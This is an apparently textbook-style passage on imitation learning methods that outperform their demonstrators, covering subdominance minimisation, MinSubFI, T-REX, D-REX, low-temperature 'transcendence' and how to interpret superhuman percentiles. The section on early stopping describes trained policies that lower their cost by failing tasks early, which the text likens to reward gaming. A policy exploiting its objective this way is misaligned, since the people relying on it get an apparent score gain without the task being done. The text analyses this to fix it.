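Demonstration D took 9 units of time with 9 units of jerk. The policy took 5 units of time with 4 units of jerk, so it beats D by a wide margin on both. The policy's subdominance relative to D is zero, and would still be zero if D had taken twice as long. Methods that measure how much worse the demonstrations are than the policy treat D very differently.

Ziebart and colleagues explain the difference with an identity. Leave out the margin and give every feature a weight and slope of 1. The total gap between the policy and a demonstration then splits into two parts:

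$$\sum_k \big|f_k(\xi) - f_k(\tilde\xi)\big| = \underbrace{\text{cost}(\tilde\xi) - \text{cost}(\xi)}_{\text{suboptimality of the demonstration}} + \; 2\underbrace{\sum_k \big[f_k(\xi) - f_k(\tilde\xi)\big]_+}_{\text{subdominance}}.$$

For A, the gap is 1 on time and 5 on jerk, for a total of 6. A's cost is 13 and the policy's is 9, so A's suboptimality is 4. The remaining 2 is twice its subdominance of 1. For D, the gap is 9, all of it suboptimality.

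Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and related methods are designed to reduce suboptimality, making the demonstrations look nearly optimal, and D affects them more than twice as much as A does. Ziebart and colleagues argue that some suboptimality is inevitable when people vary in skill, so there is no reason to minimise it. Removing it from the total gap leaves only subdominance.

The sixth demonstration, from the person who wandered off and scored (33, 9), made Syed and Schapire's criterion switch from (5, 4) to (7, 3.5). With slopes of 1, the total subdominance over the original five demonstrations is 5 for (5, 4) and 9.5 for (7, 3.5). The sixth demonstration adds zero to both, so the learner still chooses (5, 4).

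A demonstration that is bad overall can still affect the policy. Suppose someone hurls the arm at the cup and scores (2, 40). Under most weights this is the worst demonstration of all, but the policy at (5, 4) is slower by 3 and gets a penalty of 4, more than it gets from A and B combined. Ziebart and colleagues claim only that low-quality demonstrations are *typically* easy to dominate. A demonstration that is terrible on most features but extremely good on one can have more influence than any good demonstration. This fits the method's aim, since the person may have cared only about speed, but an engineer still has to check for such recordings.

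### Training the policy without a cost function

The 2022 algorithm has to solve an optimal control problem every time the weights change. This is manageable for a cursor, whose motion is simple enough for standard formulas, but Shah and colleagues consider it impractical for many realistic tasks. They also think the learned cost function limits the policy, which can only do things that are optimal for some choice of weights.

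Memarrast and colleagues had already removed the cost function for their classifier, adjusting its parameters directly to reduce subdominance. Shah and colleagues do the same for tasks that involve a sequence of actions. Their method is called Minimally Subdominant Focused Imitation, or MinSubFI. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is a neural network with parameters $\theta$ that gives a probability for each action in each state. In each round, the program runs the policy, measures the features of the resulting trajectory $\xi$, computes its mean subdominance against the demonstrations $\tilde\Xi$, and changes the parameters by

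$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \;\text{subdom}_\alpha(\xi, \tilde\Xi) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The gradient on the right points in the direction that makes the actions just taken more likely. The update moves the policy in the opposite direction, and further when subdominance is higher, so over many rounds the policy shifts towards trajectories with low subdominance. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning policy gradient with negative subdominance in place of the reward. The learner still needs the list of cost features, but nobody has to choose or infer their weights.

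One trajectory can contain thousands of actions, and it is hard to tell from a single number for the whole trajectory which ones were bad. Shah and colleagues therefore derive a formula that divides the subdominance among the states, so that existing algorithms can assign credit to individual actions. In practice, they found that applying the whole penalty in the final state worked equally well.

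Shah and Ziebart (2024), in *Minimally Subdominant Decision Transformer*, had used the same end-of-trajectory penalty with a model that learns only from recordings. Their method averaged 65.2 across nine robotics datasets, versus 74.7 for the same kind of model trained on the true reward. (The paper's text says the gap is within half a percentage point, which doesn't match its table.) Most of the gap came from three datasets taken from the training history of a partly trained policy. On the other six, their method averaged 79.5 and the model trained on the true reward averaged 81.1.

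#### Starting from recordings

Training from a random policy can fail because the slopes can become zero. If a policy is worse than the average demonstration on some feature, the slope that minimises subdominance for that feature is zero. The penalty on the feature is then 1 whatever the policy does, so the learner gets no signal to improve on it. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping the slopes above zero or starting from a reasonable policy.

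An offline version of MinSubFI produces such a policy using only the recordings. It treats each demonstration as if the policy had produced it and computes that demonstration's subdominance against the whole set. In the robot-arm example with slopes of 1, the mean subdominance is 1.4 for B's movement and 6.8 for D's, so the policy learns to act more like B than like D. Because people rather than the policy chose the actions, the method weights each demonstration by how likely it is under the current policy relative to a behavioural clone of the demonstrators. In a comparison over five random seeds, the online version dominated demonstrations more often when it started from this policy than when it started from a plain behavioural clone, with similar true returns.

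#### Learning from portions of a trajectory

A demonstration can be poor overall but contain an excellent stretch. For example, someone might let the lunar lander drift for several seconds and then land it perfectly. If a policy dominates the recording as a whole, it receives no penalty from that recording, so it learns nothing from the landing.

To use such stretches, Shah and colleagues compare short portions of trajectories, which they call snippets. The program picks a random state from a demonstration, starts the policy there, and runs it for 10% to 25% of the task's maximum length. It then divides the policy's run and the matching stretch of the demonstration into snippets of equal length. For each demonstration snippet, it finds the policy snippet that comes closest to dominating it, and it trains on the pairs where this best match still has a high subdominance. This tends to select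 the parts of a demonstration that are hardest to beat.

The guarantee for whole trajectories leaves out people who have a standard for one part of the task. The snippet version also covers them, but it requires a simulator that can start from any recorded state.

#### When stopping early looks like doing well

Cost features add up over time, so a policy can reduce all of them by ending the task early. Shah and colleagues give an example with one cost feature that adds 10 in every state except successful completion. The demonstration passes through four states before it succeeds, for a total of 40. A policy that succeeds after six states has a total of 60 and does not dominate the demonstration, but one that fails in its third state has a total of only 30 and does.

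They saw this happen when they trained from random policies on tasks whose features didn't fit the goal, and they compare it to reward gaming in ordinary reinforcement learning. They fix it by choosing a horizon with enough steps to complete the task and adding a fixed cost for each step that a short trajectory leaves unused. If the fixed cost is 10 and the horizon is seven steps, the failing policy's cost rises from 30 to 70. The percentile alone doesn't show the problem, because the failing policy does have a lower score on the listed feature. Someone has to notice that the policy is failing and that the features reward it for failing.

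#### Learning the features

MinSubFI can also learn its cost features when engineers can't list them. Given pairs of demonstrations with one labelled as preferable, it trains a small network to produce features on which the preferred demonstration comes closer to dominating the other. Shah and colleagues used three learned features and two labels, acceptable and unacceptable, in their experiments. Learning features requires annotation that the basic method doesn't need. There is also no formal guarantee that a policy that dominates demonstrations on learned features will be acceptable to the demonstrator, because the features may not capture what that person cared about.

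### How well dominance should carry over to new demonstrations

Ziebart and colleagues use the number of a trained policy's support demonstrations to bound how often it will dominate new demonstrations. To derive the bound, they imagine training the policy $N$ times, each time leaving out a different demonstration and testing the resulting policy on it.

If the demonstration left out was not a support demonstration for any feature, the policy already beat it by more than the margin on every feature. The demonstration therefore added nothing to the subdominance, and removing it leaves the best policy unchanged. That policy still dominates it, so the test succeeds. Removing a support demonstration may change the policy, and the new policy may fail to dominate the demonstration left out. The share of failures is therefore at most $|S|/N$, where $S$ is the set of demonstrations that are support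 demonstrations for at least one feature.

Leave-one-out tests of this kind give an unbiased estimate of how often a policy trained on $N-1$ demonstrations fails on a new one. Assuming that one more demonstration doesn't make training worse on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma] \ge 1 - \frac{|S|}{N}.$$

If the policy at (5, 4) were the trained optimum with both slopes at 1, its support demonstrations would be A, B and C, and the bound would be 1 − 3/5, or 40%. The policy dominates 60% of the five recordings. The bound is lower because it counts B as a failure, since the policy dominates B by less than the margin. With the slope on time at its best value of ½, E also becomes a support demonstration and the bound drops to 20%. The bound is more useful when there are many demonstrations and only a few are hard to beat.

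The bound holds on average over possible sets of training demonstrations, so a particular policy can do worse than its own bound. Ziebart and colleagues state the combined bound only for the version of subdominance that takes the largest penalty. For the summed version, they give a separate bound for each feature. In the example with slopes of 1, time and jerk each have two support demonstrations, so the policy should do at least as well as 60% of new demonstrations on time and 60% on jerk. Those two figures alone guarantee dominance over only 20%, because the 40% it may fail to match on time and the 40% on jerk could be different demonstrations. Memarrast and colleagues later state the combined bound for the summed version too.

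The argument requires that removing a non-support demonstration leave the trained policy unchanged. This could fail if training gets stuck at different solutions on different runs. Memarrast and colleagues and Shah and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the set of achievable feature scores is convex, meaning that any average of two achievable scores is also achievable. An arm that could only achieve (5, 4) or (7, 3.5) would violate this assumption. Training also has to find the global optimum. Memarrast and colleagues warn that these conditions may be unrealistic for complex models such as the multilayer neural networks that MinSubFI uses. For MinSubFI, the bound is better understood as motivation for the method than as a guarantee about a trained network.

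Randomness in the policy weakens the bound further. In the preprint of their paper, Memarrast and colleagues count a demonstration as a support demonstration if it is one for at least one behaviour the policy might produce. If a policy gives every possible behaviour some probability, nearly all demonstrations could qualify and the bound would be close to zero. They note that the bound is useful only if the model becomes deterministic or nearly so, which requires it to overfit the training data.

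#### A bound from the mean and the spread

Ziebart and colleagues derive a second bound from the mean $\tilde\mu$ and standard deviation $\tilde\sigma$ of the subdominance across $N$ demonstrations. A policy that fails to dominate a new demonstration has a subdominance of at least 1 against it. If the mean is well below 1 and the values don't vary much, a version of Chebyshev's inequality limits how often this can happen:

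$$\gamma \ge 1 - \frac{1}{N} - \frac{N^2-1}{N^2}\cdot\frac{\tilde\sigma^2}{(1-\tilde\mu)^2}, \qquad \text{provided that } \tilde\mu < 1.$$

With 100 demonstrations, a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the bound is about 93%. In the robot-arm example with slopes of 1, the mean is exactly 1.0, so the bound doesn't apply. Using the best slopes lowers the mean to 0.9, but the last term is then so large that the bound is far below zero and therefore uninformative. Even under perfect conditions, the bound can't exceed $1 - 1/N$, which is 80% for five demonstrations.

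The inequality relies on the measured subdominances and the next one coming from the same distribution. Subdominances measured on the training demonstrations tend to be too low, because the learner chose the policy to make them low. Measuring them on demonstrations that the learner has not seen is safer.

Both bounds assume that new demonstrations are drawn independently from the same population as the training demonstrations. So a policy trained on novices has no guarantee against experts, even if it has few support demonstrations.

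#### What the method learns with unlimited data

Subdominance is a stand-in for the percentile, and minimising a stand-in can lead to the wrong answer even with unlimited data. A learning method is Fisher consistent if this doesn't happen. Some earlier margin-based methods are not Fisher consistent. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three actions that people choose 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. Maximum margin planning, one of these earlier methods, can give all three the same cost and so fail to pick the most common one.

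Minimising subdominance is provably Fisher consistent if the learner has data on the whole population and may rescale each feature with any strictly increasing function. Such rescaling doesn't change which behaviours dominate which. A flexible enough rescaling brings the subdominance to 0 for every demonstration the policy dominates and to 1 for every other demonstration. The mean subdominance then equals the share of demonstrations the policy fails to dominate, so minimising it maximises $\gamma$, the share the policy does dominate.

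This holds for the version that takes the largest penalty. The summed version adds up the share of people the policy beats on each feature and maximises that total, which can select a different policy. Suppose one policy does at least as well as 80% of people on time and 80% on jerk, but different people beat it on each, so it dominates 60% of people. Another does at least as well as 70% on each, and the same people beat it on both, so it dominates 70%. The summed version selects the first policy because its shares total 160% rather than 140%, even though it dominates fewer people.

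### The cursor experiment

Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2022 algorithm on the mouse-pointing recordings, in which 20 people each performed 300 tasks. They randomly chose 200 of the tasks for training and kept 100 for testing. The policy had to dominate people on all six cost features. The researchers used the summed version of subdominance with ratios, so that long and short movements would count about equally.

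Cleaning the recordings cut the motionless stretches and removed glitches in which the cursor jumped elsewhere for a single sample, sometimes to the corner of the display. Every cleaned recording dominated its original, so the policy had to meet a higher standard.

They compared their method, subdominance minimisation, with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, for which they ran the optimal trajectory under the learned weights. Both methods used the same features and could compute optimal movements exactly. Subdominance minimisation dominated 78% of the test demonstrations, compared with 50% for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

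Some advantage was to be expected because the method was designed to raise the percentile, but the size of the gap still shows that the choice of training objective matters. The test used human recordings, whereas most earlier work on demonstrations of mixed quality used computer-generated ones. The data were split by task, so the test checked whether the policy could handle new targets but not whether it would dominate new people.

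Ziebart and colleagues also tested how much the results depended on the amount of data. They trained each method on single tasks from the test set and compared the resulting movements with those learned from all 200 training tasks. Under the weights from the full training set, the average cost of the movements learned from one task was 1.03% higher for subdominance minimisation and 3.68% higher for the maximum-entropy method.

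The most informative test checked whether the maximum-entropy method did worse only because of outliers, in which case deleting them should help. Ziebart and colleagues removed increasing shares of the slowest training demonstrations for each task. The maximum-entropy method improved most sharply when the very slowest were removed, and it eventually reached 72%, but it never matched the 78% that subdominance minimisation had achieved with all the demonstrations included.

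Subdominance minimisation got slowly worse as more training demonstrations were removed, and the maximum-entropy method performed better once 70% or more were gone. The slowest demonstrations take a long time to reach the target, but they probably also have some of the lowest summed squared speeds. That would make them support demonstrations on speed, and without them training would do less to keep the cursor's speed low. The test set still contained slow, gentle movements, and the policy dominated fewer of them.

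When Ziebart and colleagues also removed the slowest demonstrations from the test set, the reversal disappeared, and subdominance minimisation stayed ahead at every level of cleaning. Cleaning only the training data had broken the assumption behind both bounds, that the training and test demonstrations come from the same population. An engineer who discards demonstrations that look bad may therefore lower the policy's percentile among the people who will judge it.

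## Other ways a learner can beat its teachers

Training for dominance usually requires someone to list the cost features and say that less of each is better. Two other kinds of method don't need this list. Reward extrapolation learns from ranked demonstrations what makes some better than others, then trains a policy to go further in the same direction. Denoising follows the demonstrators' most common choice, which avoids mistakes that only a few of them make.

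Both compare the policy with its demonstrators on a single score, the true return. This is the total reward a trajectory earns under the task's real reward function, which the experimenter has but the learner isn't given. A policy can earn a higher true return than every demonstrator without Pareto dominating any of them.

### Learning from a ranking

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX. It starts from a set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best, and needs neither the demonstrators' actions nor their scores. A neural network $\hat r_\theta$ gives each state a reward, and the predicted return of a trajectory is the sum of these rewards. Training adjusts the network so that better-ranked trajectories get higher predicted returns. The loss adds up a penalty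 for each pair in which $\xi_j$ ranks above $\xi_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\xi_i \prec \xi_j} \log \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in \xi_j} \hat r_\theta(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in \xi_i} \hat r_\theta(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in \xi_j} \hat r_\theta(s)}.$$

The fraction is the probability the network assigns to the correct order. If the network predicts a return of 3 for the better trajectory and 1 for the worse one, the fraction is 88% and the penalty is 0.13. If the predictions are swapped, the fraction is 12% and the penalty is 2.13. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the learned reward.

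A learner has little room to improve on its demonstrations if it infers a reward that makes them look nearly optimal. If it instead learns a reward that explains a ranking of the demonstrations, that reward can give an unseen trajectory a higher return than the best demonstration. This helps only if the ranking is mostly right and the learned reward still tracks the true return beyond the demonstrated range.

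In most of the experiments, the demonstrators were partly trained programs and their demonstrations were ranked by true return. T-REX beat the best of 12 demonstrations in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and T-REX averaged 221. A simulated one-legged robot called Hopper travelled 15.1 units after training on demonstrations that reached at most 3.7, nearly as far as the 15.9 it travelled when trained on the true reward. But a four-legged robot trained with T-REX on one set of demonstrations travelled only 7.3 units, while the best demonstration in that set reached 54.6.

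Brown and colleagues also used recordings of novice human players, again ranked by true score.

| Game | Best novice | Average novice | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 2,864 | 20,000 |
| Q*bert | 875 | 440 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 290 | 1,092 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 818 | 551 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 1,275 | 0 |

The three wins are large, but the novices were weak. For comparison, other researchers had used a Q*bert demonstration that scored 99,450. The Atari results also come from the best of three training runs, chosen by true score, and an engineer without access to the true reward could not make that choice. T-REX failed in the two games that involve finding a way through a maze while pursuing several goals.

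The ranking does not have to be perfect. On Hopper, T-REX coped with errors in up to about 15% of the pairs. When crowd workers compared videos of the Atari demonstrations, their majority judgements matched the true scores between 59% and 88% of the time, depending on the game. With these judgements, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. The ranking can also come from the order in which a program produced its attempts while practising, on the assumption that later ones were better. On most of the robot tasks, this worked about as well as ranking the attempts by true return.

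### Making the ranking with noise

Ranking demonstrations may be tedious, and old recordings often come without rankings. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, a method that generates rankings automatically. D-REX first trains a behavioural clone of the demonstrator. It then runs the clone many times, replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones, and ranks runs with fewer random actions higher. T-REX learns a reward from this ranking.

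The method assumes that the clone is better than random behaviour and that more noise makes it worse. The learner therefore treats what becomes rarer as noise increases as desirable and what becomes more common as undesirable. It can ignore anything that is equally common at every noise level.

The same paper gives a condition under which a learned reward is good enough to beat the demonstrator. Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most one. Write $J$ for the expected true return, $\pi^*$ for the best possible policy and $J(\mathcal D)$ for the average true return of the demonstrations. The learned policy is certain to beat that average if

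$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\lambda}.$$

The left side is how far the average demonstration falls short of the best possible return. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference, across all features, between the best policy's expected total and the learned policy's. It is small if reinforcement learning has found a policy that behaves much like the best one. The term $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the learned reward's largest error in any single state. The discount factor $\lambda$ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less, and dividing by $1-\lambda$ accounts for errors building up over time.

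If $\lambda$ is 0.99 and the reward is never wrong by more than 0.05, the last term is 10. With an $\epsilon_\Phi$ of 3, the demonstrations would have to fall short of the best possible return by more than 13 on average for the guarantee to apply. The proof shows that the learned policy falls short by at most the right-hand side, so it must do better than demonstrations that fall short by more.

The condition explains why poor demonstrators are easier to beat. It is sufficient but not necessary, and an engineer can't check it without knowing the true reward. It also concerns the average demonstration, so it doesn't guarantee that the learner will beat the best one.

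Rankings help by reducing the error in the learned reward. In the robot-arm example, demonstration A scored 4 on time and 9 on jerk, while B scored 5 on both. Someone who ranks A above B must weight time more than four times as heavily as jerk, which rules out every other combination of weights. Brown and colleagues calculate that each randomly chosen correct comparison would remove about half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven comparisons would remove about 99%. They acknowledge that random comparisons under the true reward are not available in practice. D-REX uses noisy runs as a substitute, but these are not guaranteed to be as informative.

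D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it reached a true return of 973 after learning from a single demonstration that scored 188. In the Atari game Beam Rider, it averaged 7,220, while the best demonstration scored 2,216. The exception was Pong, where it lost by an average of 9.5 points although one of its demonstrations had won by 14. These figures also come from the best of three training runs.

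Because random actions tend to end a game early, D-REX might have learned only to stay alive. Brown and colleagues therefore compared it with a program that earned one point for every time step it survived, and D-REX did better in every Atari game except Pong.

### Replacing the noise ranking

The pairwise loss uses the order of the noise levels but not their size. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) proved that with three noise levels, minimising this loss puts the middle trajectory's predicted return exactly halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% therefore give the same predicted returns as levels of 0%, 50% and 100%, even though 1% noise may barely affect a policy.

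"Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression" found that when noise was added to well-trained policies in ten tasks, performance followed an S-shaped curve whose shape varied by task. The paper's method makes a first estimate of the reward from the demonstrations, uses it to score noisy runs, fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, and trains a new reward to match the curve. On three simulated robots, the resulting policies improved on the demonstrations by 141% to 192%, compared with 39% to 89% for D-REX, an earlier method. The learned reward had a correlation of about 0.95 with the true one. It is unclear how large a gain this is over D-REX, whose correlation on Hopper is 0.797 in the paper's introduction but −0.023 in its results section. A physical robot also learned a table-tennis stroke that returned the ball 32% faster, with 40% more topspin, than the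 person who demonstrated it.

Random noise has other drawbacks. In *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) point out that its effect depends on whether it hits the states that matter, and that it may produce only some of the ways a task can go badly. They instead made policies worse systematically and recovered rewards that matched the true reward at least as well.

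More recent methods don't use the ranking. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies people who know what to do but have poor controls, such as a joystick that makes them switch modes to move a robot arm along different axes. Its method gives each state in a demonstration a value that rises towards the end of the recording, and rewards the robot for reaching states with higher values. If the robot finds a shortcut between two states whose values it can predict confidently, the method interpolates values for the states in between. For example, the robot might take five steps to make the same progress that took the person 40.

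On a real robot arm, the learned policy picked up and placed an object in 12 seconds, while a behavioural clone took 100. The method assumes that the demonstrator reached the right goal and would have reached it sooner with better controls. That assumption fails for the people who steered their cursor around a menu, so the method would wrongly treat their detour as wasted time.

*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) adds a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states. By the paper's own account, the method beats its demonstrators partly because the true reward is aligned with seeking novelty. Each of these methods still needs a signal for what counts as better, whether that is a ranking, the absence of noise, progress towards an endpoint or novelty.

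### Extrapolation follows the trend it finds

Suppose someone ranks the five robot-arm demonstrations from best to worst as A (4, 9), B (5, 5), E (7, 7), C (8, 3) and D (9, 9), with time and jerk scores in parentheses. This is also their order from fastest to slowest. Any cost function that weights time more than four times as heavily as jerk orders all ten pairs correctly.

The arm could also hurl itself at the cup, which scores (2, 40). If time matters ten times as much as jerk, hurling has a weighted total of 60, against 49 for A, the best demonstration, so hurling is worse. If time matters twenty times as much, the totals are 80 and 89, so hurling is better. Both weightings fit the ranking equally well because none of the five demonstrations was so violent. A learner that settles on the second weighting will train the arm to hurl itself at the cup, which is an improvement if the person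 cared that much about speed and a failure otherwise.

The problem is worse when the ranking contains a misleading trend. If the better demonstrations were also longer, the learned reward may favour length itself. In Pong, T-REX learned a reward that gave higher values to long games without a clear winner. Noise-based rankings can similarly turn a demonstrator's habits into goals. If a driver always follows too closely, the clone copies the habit, and adding random steering and braking disrupts it. Close following is then more common in the less noisy runs, which D-REX ranks higher, so D-REX may learn to reward it.

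*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* works with the whole set of rewards that fit the demonstrations, rather than a single reward, given stated limits on how suboptimal each demonstrator was. Comparisons between trajectories add constraints that shrink the set. In the robot-arm example, the set would still contain both weightings, which would at least show the engineer that the ranking doesn't determine whether hurling is acceptable.

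### Outvoting individual mistakes

A program can also outperform people by learning to predict what they do, without any ranking or reward. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the title word for cases where a model trained to imitate several experts earns a higher expected reward than the best of them.

They first show that exact imitation can't achieve this when every expert contributes equally to every situation. Let $f_i$ be the policy of expert $i$, and let $R(f_i)$ be its expected reward. With unlimited data, a model $\hat f$ that predicts the $k$ experts as well as possible gives each action the average of the probabilities they give it. Expected reward is linear in these probabilities, so

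$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

The model matches the average expert, for the same reason that a policy with average features has average cost.

The result changes if the model picks its most probable action more often than the experts did. Programs that generate text or moves have a setting for this, called temperature. A temperature of $\tau$ raises each probability $q(y)$ to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

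$$q_\tau(y) = \frac{q(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} q(y')^{1/\tau}}.$$

At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely action.

Two chess players face a position with one good move and two blunders. Each finds the good move 40% of the time and otherwise plays a blunder, but they favour different blunders. Averaging their choices gives 40% to the good move and 30% to each blunder. A model that samples from this average also plays the good move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1 it plays the good move about 90% of the time, and near zero it always does.

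Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the experts, although the winning action needs only more support than any other. They prove that sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best expert if and only if always choosing the most probable action does. Always choosing the most probable action beats, for example, a single expert who knows the right answer but sometimes acts at random. It also beats the best of several experts who each know one part of a subject and guess uniformly elsewhere, provided that the test covers more than one part. The other experts' guesses spread evenly over all the answers, so the expert who knows the subject makes the right answer the most probable.

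#### The chess experiment

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained models on human games from the chess site Lichess, limited to players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in a written record of the moves. They had no picture of the board, no rules and no information about the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three levels of difficulty.

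At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500, better than anyone they had learned from. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the best of them. The ratings are not perfectly comparable, because the models were rated on games against an engine rather than against people. But Zhang and colleagues calibrated the engine's rating on Lichess using programs that imitate human players, and the first model's lead of several hundred points over its teachers is too large to dismiss.

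Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In 100 games played by the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched the engine's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. This fits the idea that weaker players play reasonably for much of a game and then blunder, often in different ways from one another.

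Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its data were less diverse. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in that way. If stronger players' errors are more alike, a vote can't remove as many of them. To check this, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times. Moves varied most in the data from players rated up to 1000 and least in the data from players rated up to 1500.

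This supports the explanation but does not prove it. The measurement mostly covers openings and endgames, because positions in the middle of a game rarely repeat. Players can also vary their moves without making independent mistakes. The results would be much the same if a model of this size could not exceed about 1500 without seeing the board.

Zhang and colleagues say that the experiment shows the removal of errors, but provides no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

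### Specialists and facts nobody knew

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish denoising from two other ways an imitator can outperform its sources. They invented a world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, connected by about 54,500 facts. Simulated experts wrote short paragraphs about these facts, knowing some and getting others wrong. The researchers trained language models on the paragraphs and tested how many facts each model could complete correctly.

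In the denoising test, 100 experts were each right about a random 20% of the facts, and their errors were independent. So on a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the truth and the other 80 gave many different wrong answers. The model was right over 80% of the time when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert, as the theory predicts.

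Skill selection works when people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test that covers both fields equally, each scores 60%, and so does a model that imitates an equal mixture of the two. If each expert instead writes 80% of the text in their own field, the model is right $0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 78\%$ of the time, even at a temperature of 1. The earlier proof doesn't apply here because the experts no longer contribute equally to every question.

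For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that imitation without low temperature can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r_x$ is an expert's expected reward on question $x$ and $g$ is the share of the text about $x$ that comes from that expert. On balance, the better expert on a question has to be the one who writes more about it. In the invented world, models reached nearly perfect accuracy from experts who each knew as little as 1% of the facts, provided that there were enough experts and they mostly kept to what they knew.

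Skill generalisation is the hardest of the three because no single expert knows the answer. A question might ask which award a film's writer received, when one expert knows who wrote the film and another knows which award that writer received. The training data included 80,000 examples in which one expert knew both facts, so that the model could learn to combine them. The model correctly answered 34% of questions that needed facts from two different experts, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Writing the individual facts in more varied language raised its accuracy to 37%.

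Abreu and colleagues explain this result by supposing that models tend to learn simple solutions. Memorising each combined answer requires one entry per example, while a model that can chain facts needs to store only the individual facts. With 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, chaining should be simpler, but the model still got about two thirds of the questions wrong. Accuracy rose above 60% when the model could write down the intermediate fact before answering. The problem then becomes one of selection again, because the model can retrieve each fact from text written by someone who knew it.

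### Mistakes that people share

Like behavioural cloning, voting can't remove a mistake that most people share, and it can make the mistake more frequent. Suppose 60% of players fall for the same trap in a chess opening. A model that samples like the players also falls for it 60% of the time, but at a temperature near zero it falls for it every time. The model is then worse than the average player in that position, though it may still have a higher rating overall because it avoids so many other mistakes.

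More data from the same population doesn't help, since it only confirms that the trap is the usual move. Abreu and colleagues note that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it, so their errors are rarely independent. Selection can correct a shared misconception if the people who know better write most of the text on the subject, but it makes things worse if they don't. If the lawyer and the cryptographer each wrote only 20% of the text in their own field and 80% in the other's, a model imitating them would be right 42% of the time, compared with 60% for either of them.

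## How to read a superhuman percentile

A superhuman percentile condenses many comparisons into one number, so policies with the same percentile can differ greatly in whom they beat and by how much. A chess rating similarly condenses thousands of positions, so a model can fall for the same trap every time and still be rated higher than the players it learned from.

### What the 78% counts

In the cursor experiment, the policy trained by subdominance minimisation dominated 78% of the test demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues counted recordings, so this doesn't mean the policy was better than 78% of people. With 20 people and 100 test tasks, there are about 2,000 recordings, and the policy dominated about 1,560 of them.

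A total of 1,560 dominated recordings could come from very different results for individual people. The policy might have dominated 78 of each person's 100 recordings, or all 100 from each of 15 people and only 12 from each of the other five. If beating a person means dominating more than half of their recordings, the policy beats all 20 people in the first case but only 15 (75%) in the second. A separate percentile for each person would distinguish the two cases.

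The test also used new tasks but the same 20 people. If one of them moves unusually gently, training has already adjusted the policy to that person's style. One could test on new people without collecting more data by training on 19 people's recordings, testing on the remaining person, and repeating this for each of the 20. The percentile would probably be somewhat lower than 78%, because the policy would sometimes be compared with a style it had never been trained to beat.

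Even that percentile would apply only to people like these 20, none of whom had a motor impairment. The same policy would probably rank lower among professional gamers and higher among people with a tremor.

### A weak reference raises the percentile

A percentile depends on the reference population as much as on the policy. *Superhuman Fairness* shows this clearly, partly because its reference population is artificial.

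Memarrast and colleagues describe their classifier as outperforming human decisions, but no person made the decisions in their experiments. They set aside half the data for testing and split the other half at random 50 times. For each split, they trained an existing fairness method on one part and recorded its decisions on the other. Each of the 50 resulting sets stands in for one human decision-maker. They repeated the experiment with random errors added to the data behind the decisions, to imitate less reliable people.

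One of their datasets, Adult, consists of census records, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. One of the methods they compared with their own, post_proc_dp, adjusts an ordinary classifier's predictions so that two groups receive favourable predictions at similar rates. Without noise, it dominated 16% of the reference decisions. With noise, it did worse on all four measures, but its percentile rose to 86%.

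The percentile rose because the reference decisions got worse faster than the method did. The same thing can happen with the robot arm. The policy that scores 5 on time and 4 on jerk dominates three of the five demonstrations, or 60%. Suppose the five people come back tired and each takes 5 units longer, with 5 more units of jerk, while the policy slips to 7 on time and 6 on jerk. The policy is now slower and jerkier, but it dominates all five demonstrations, or 100%.

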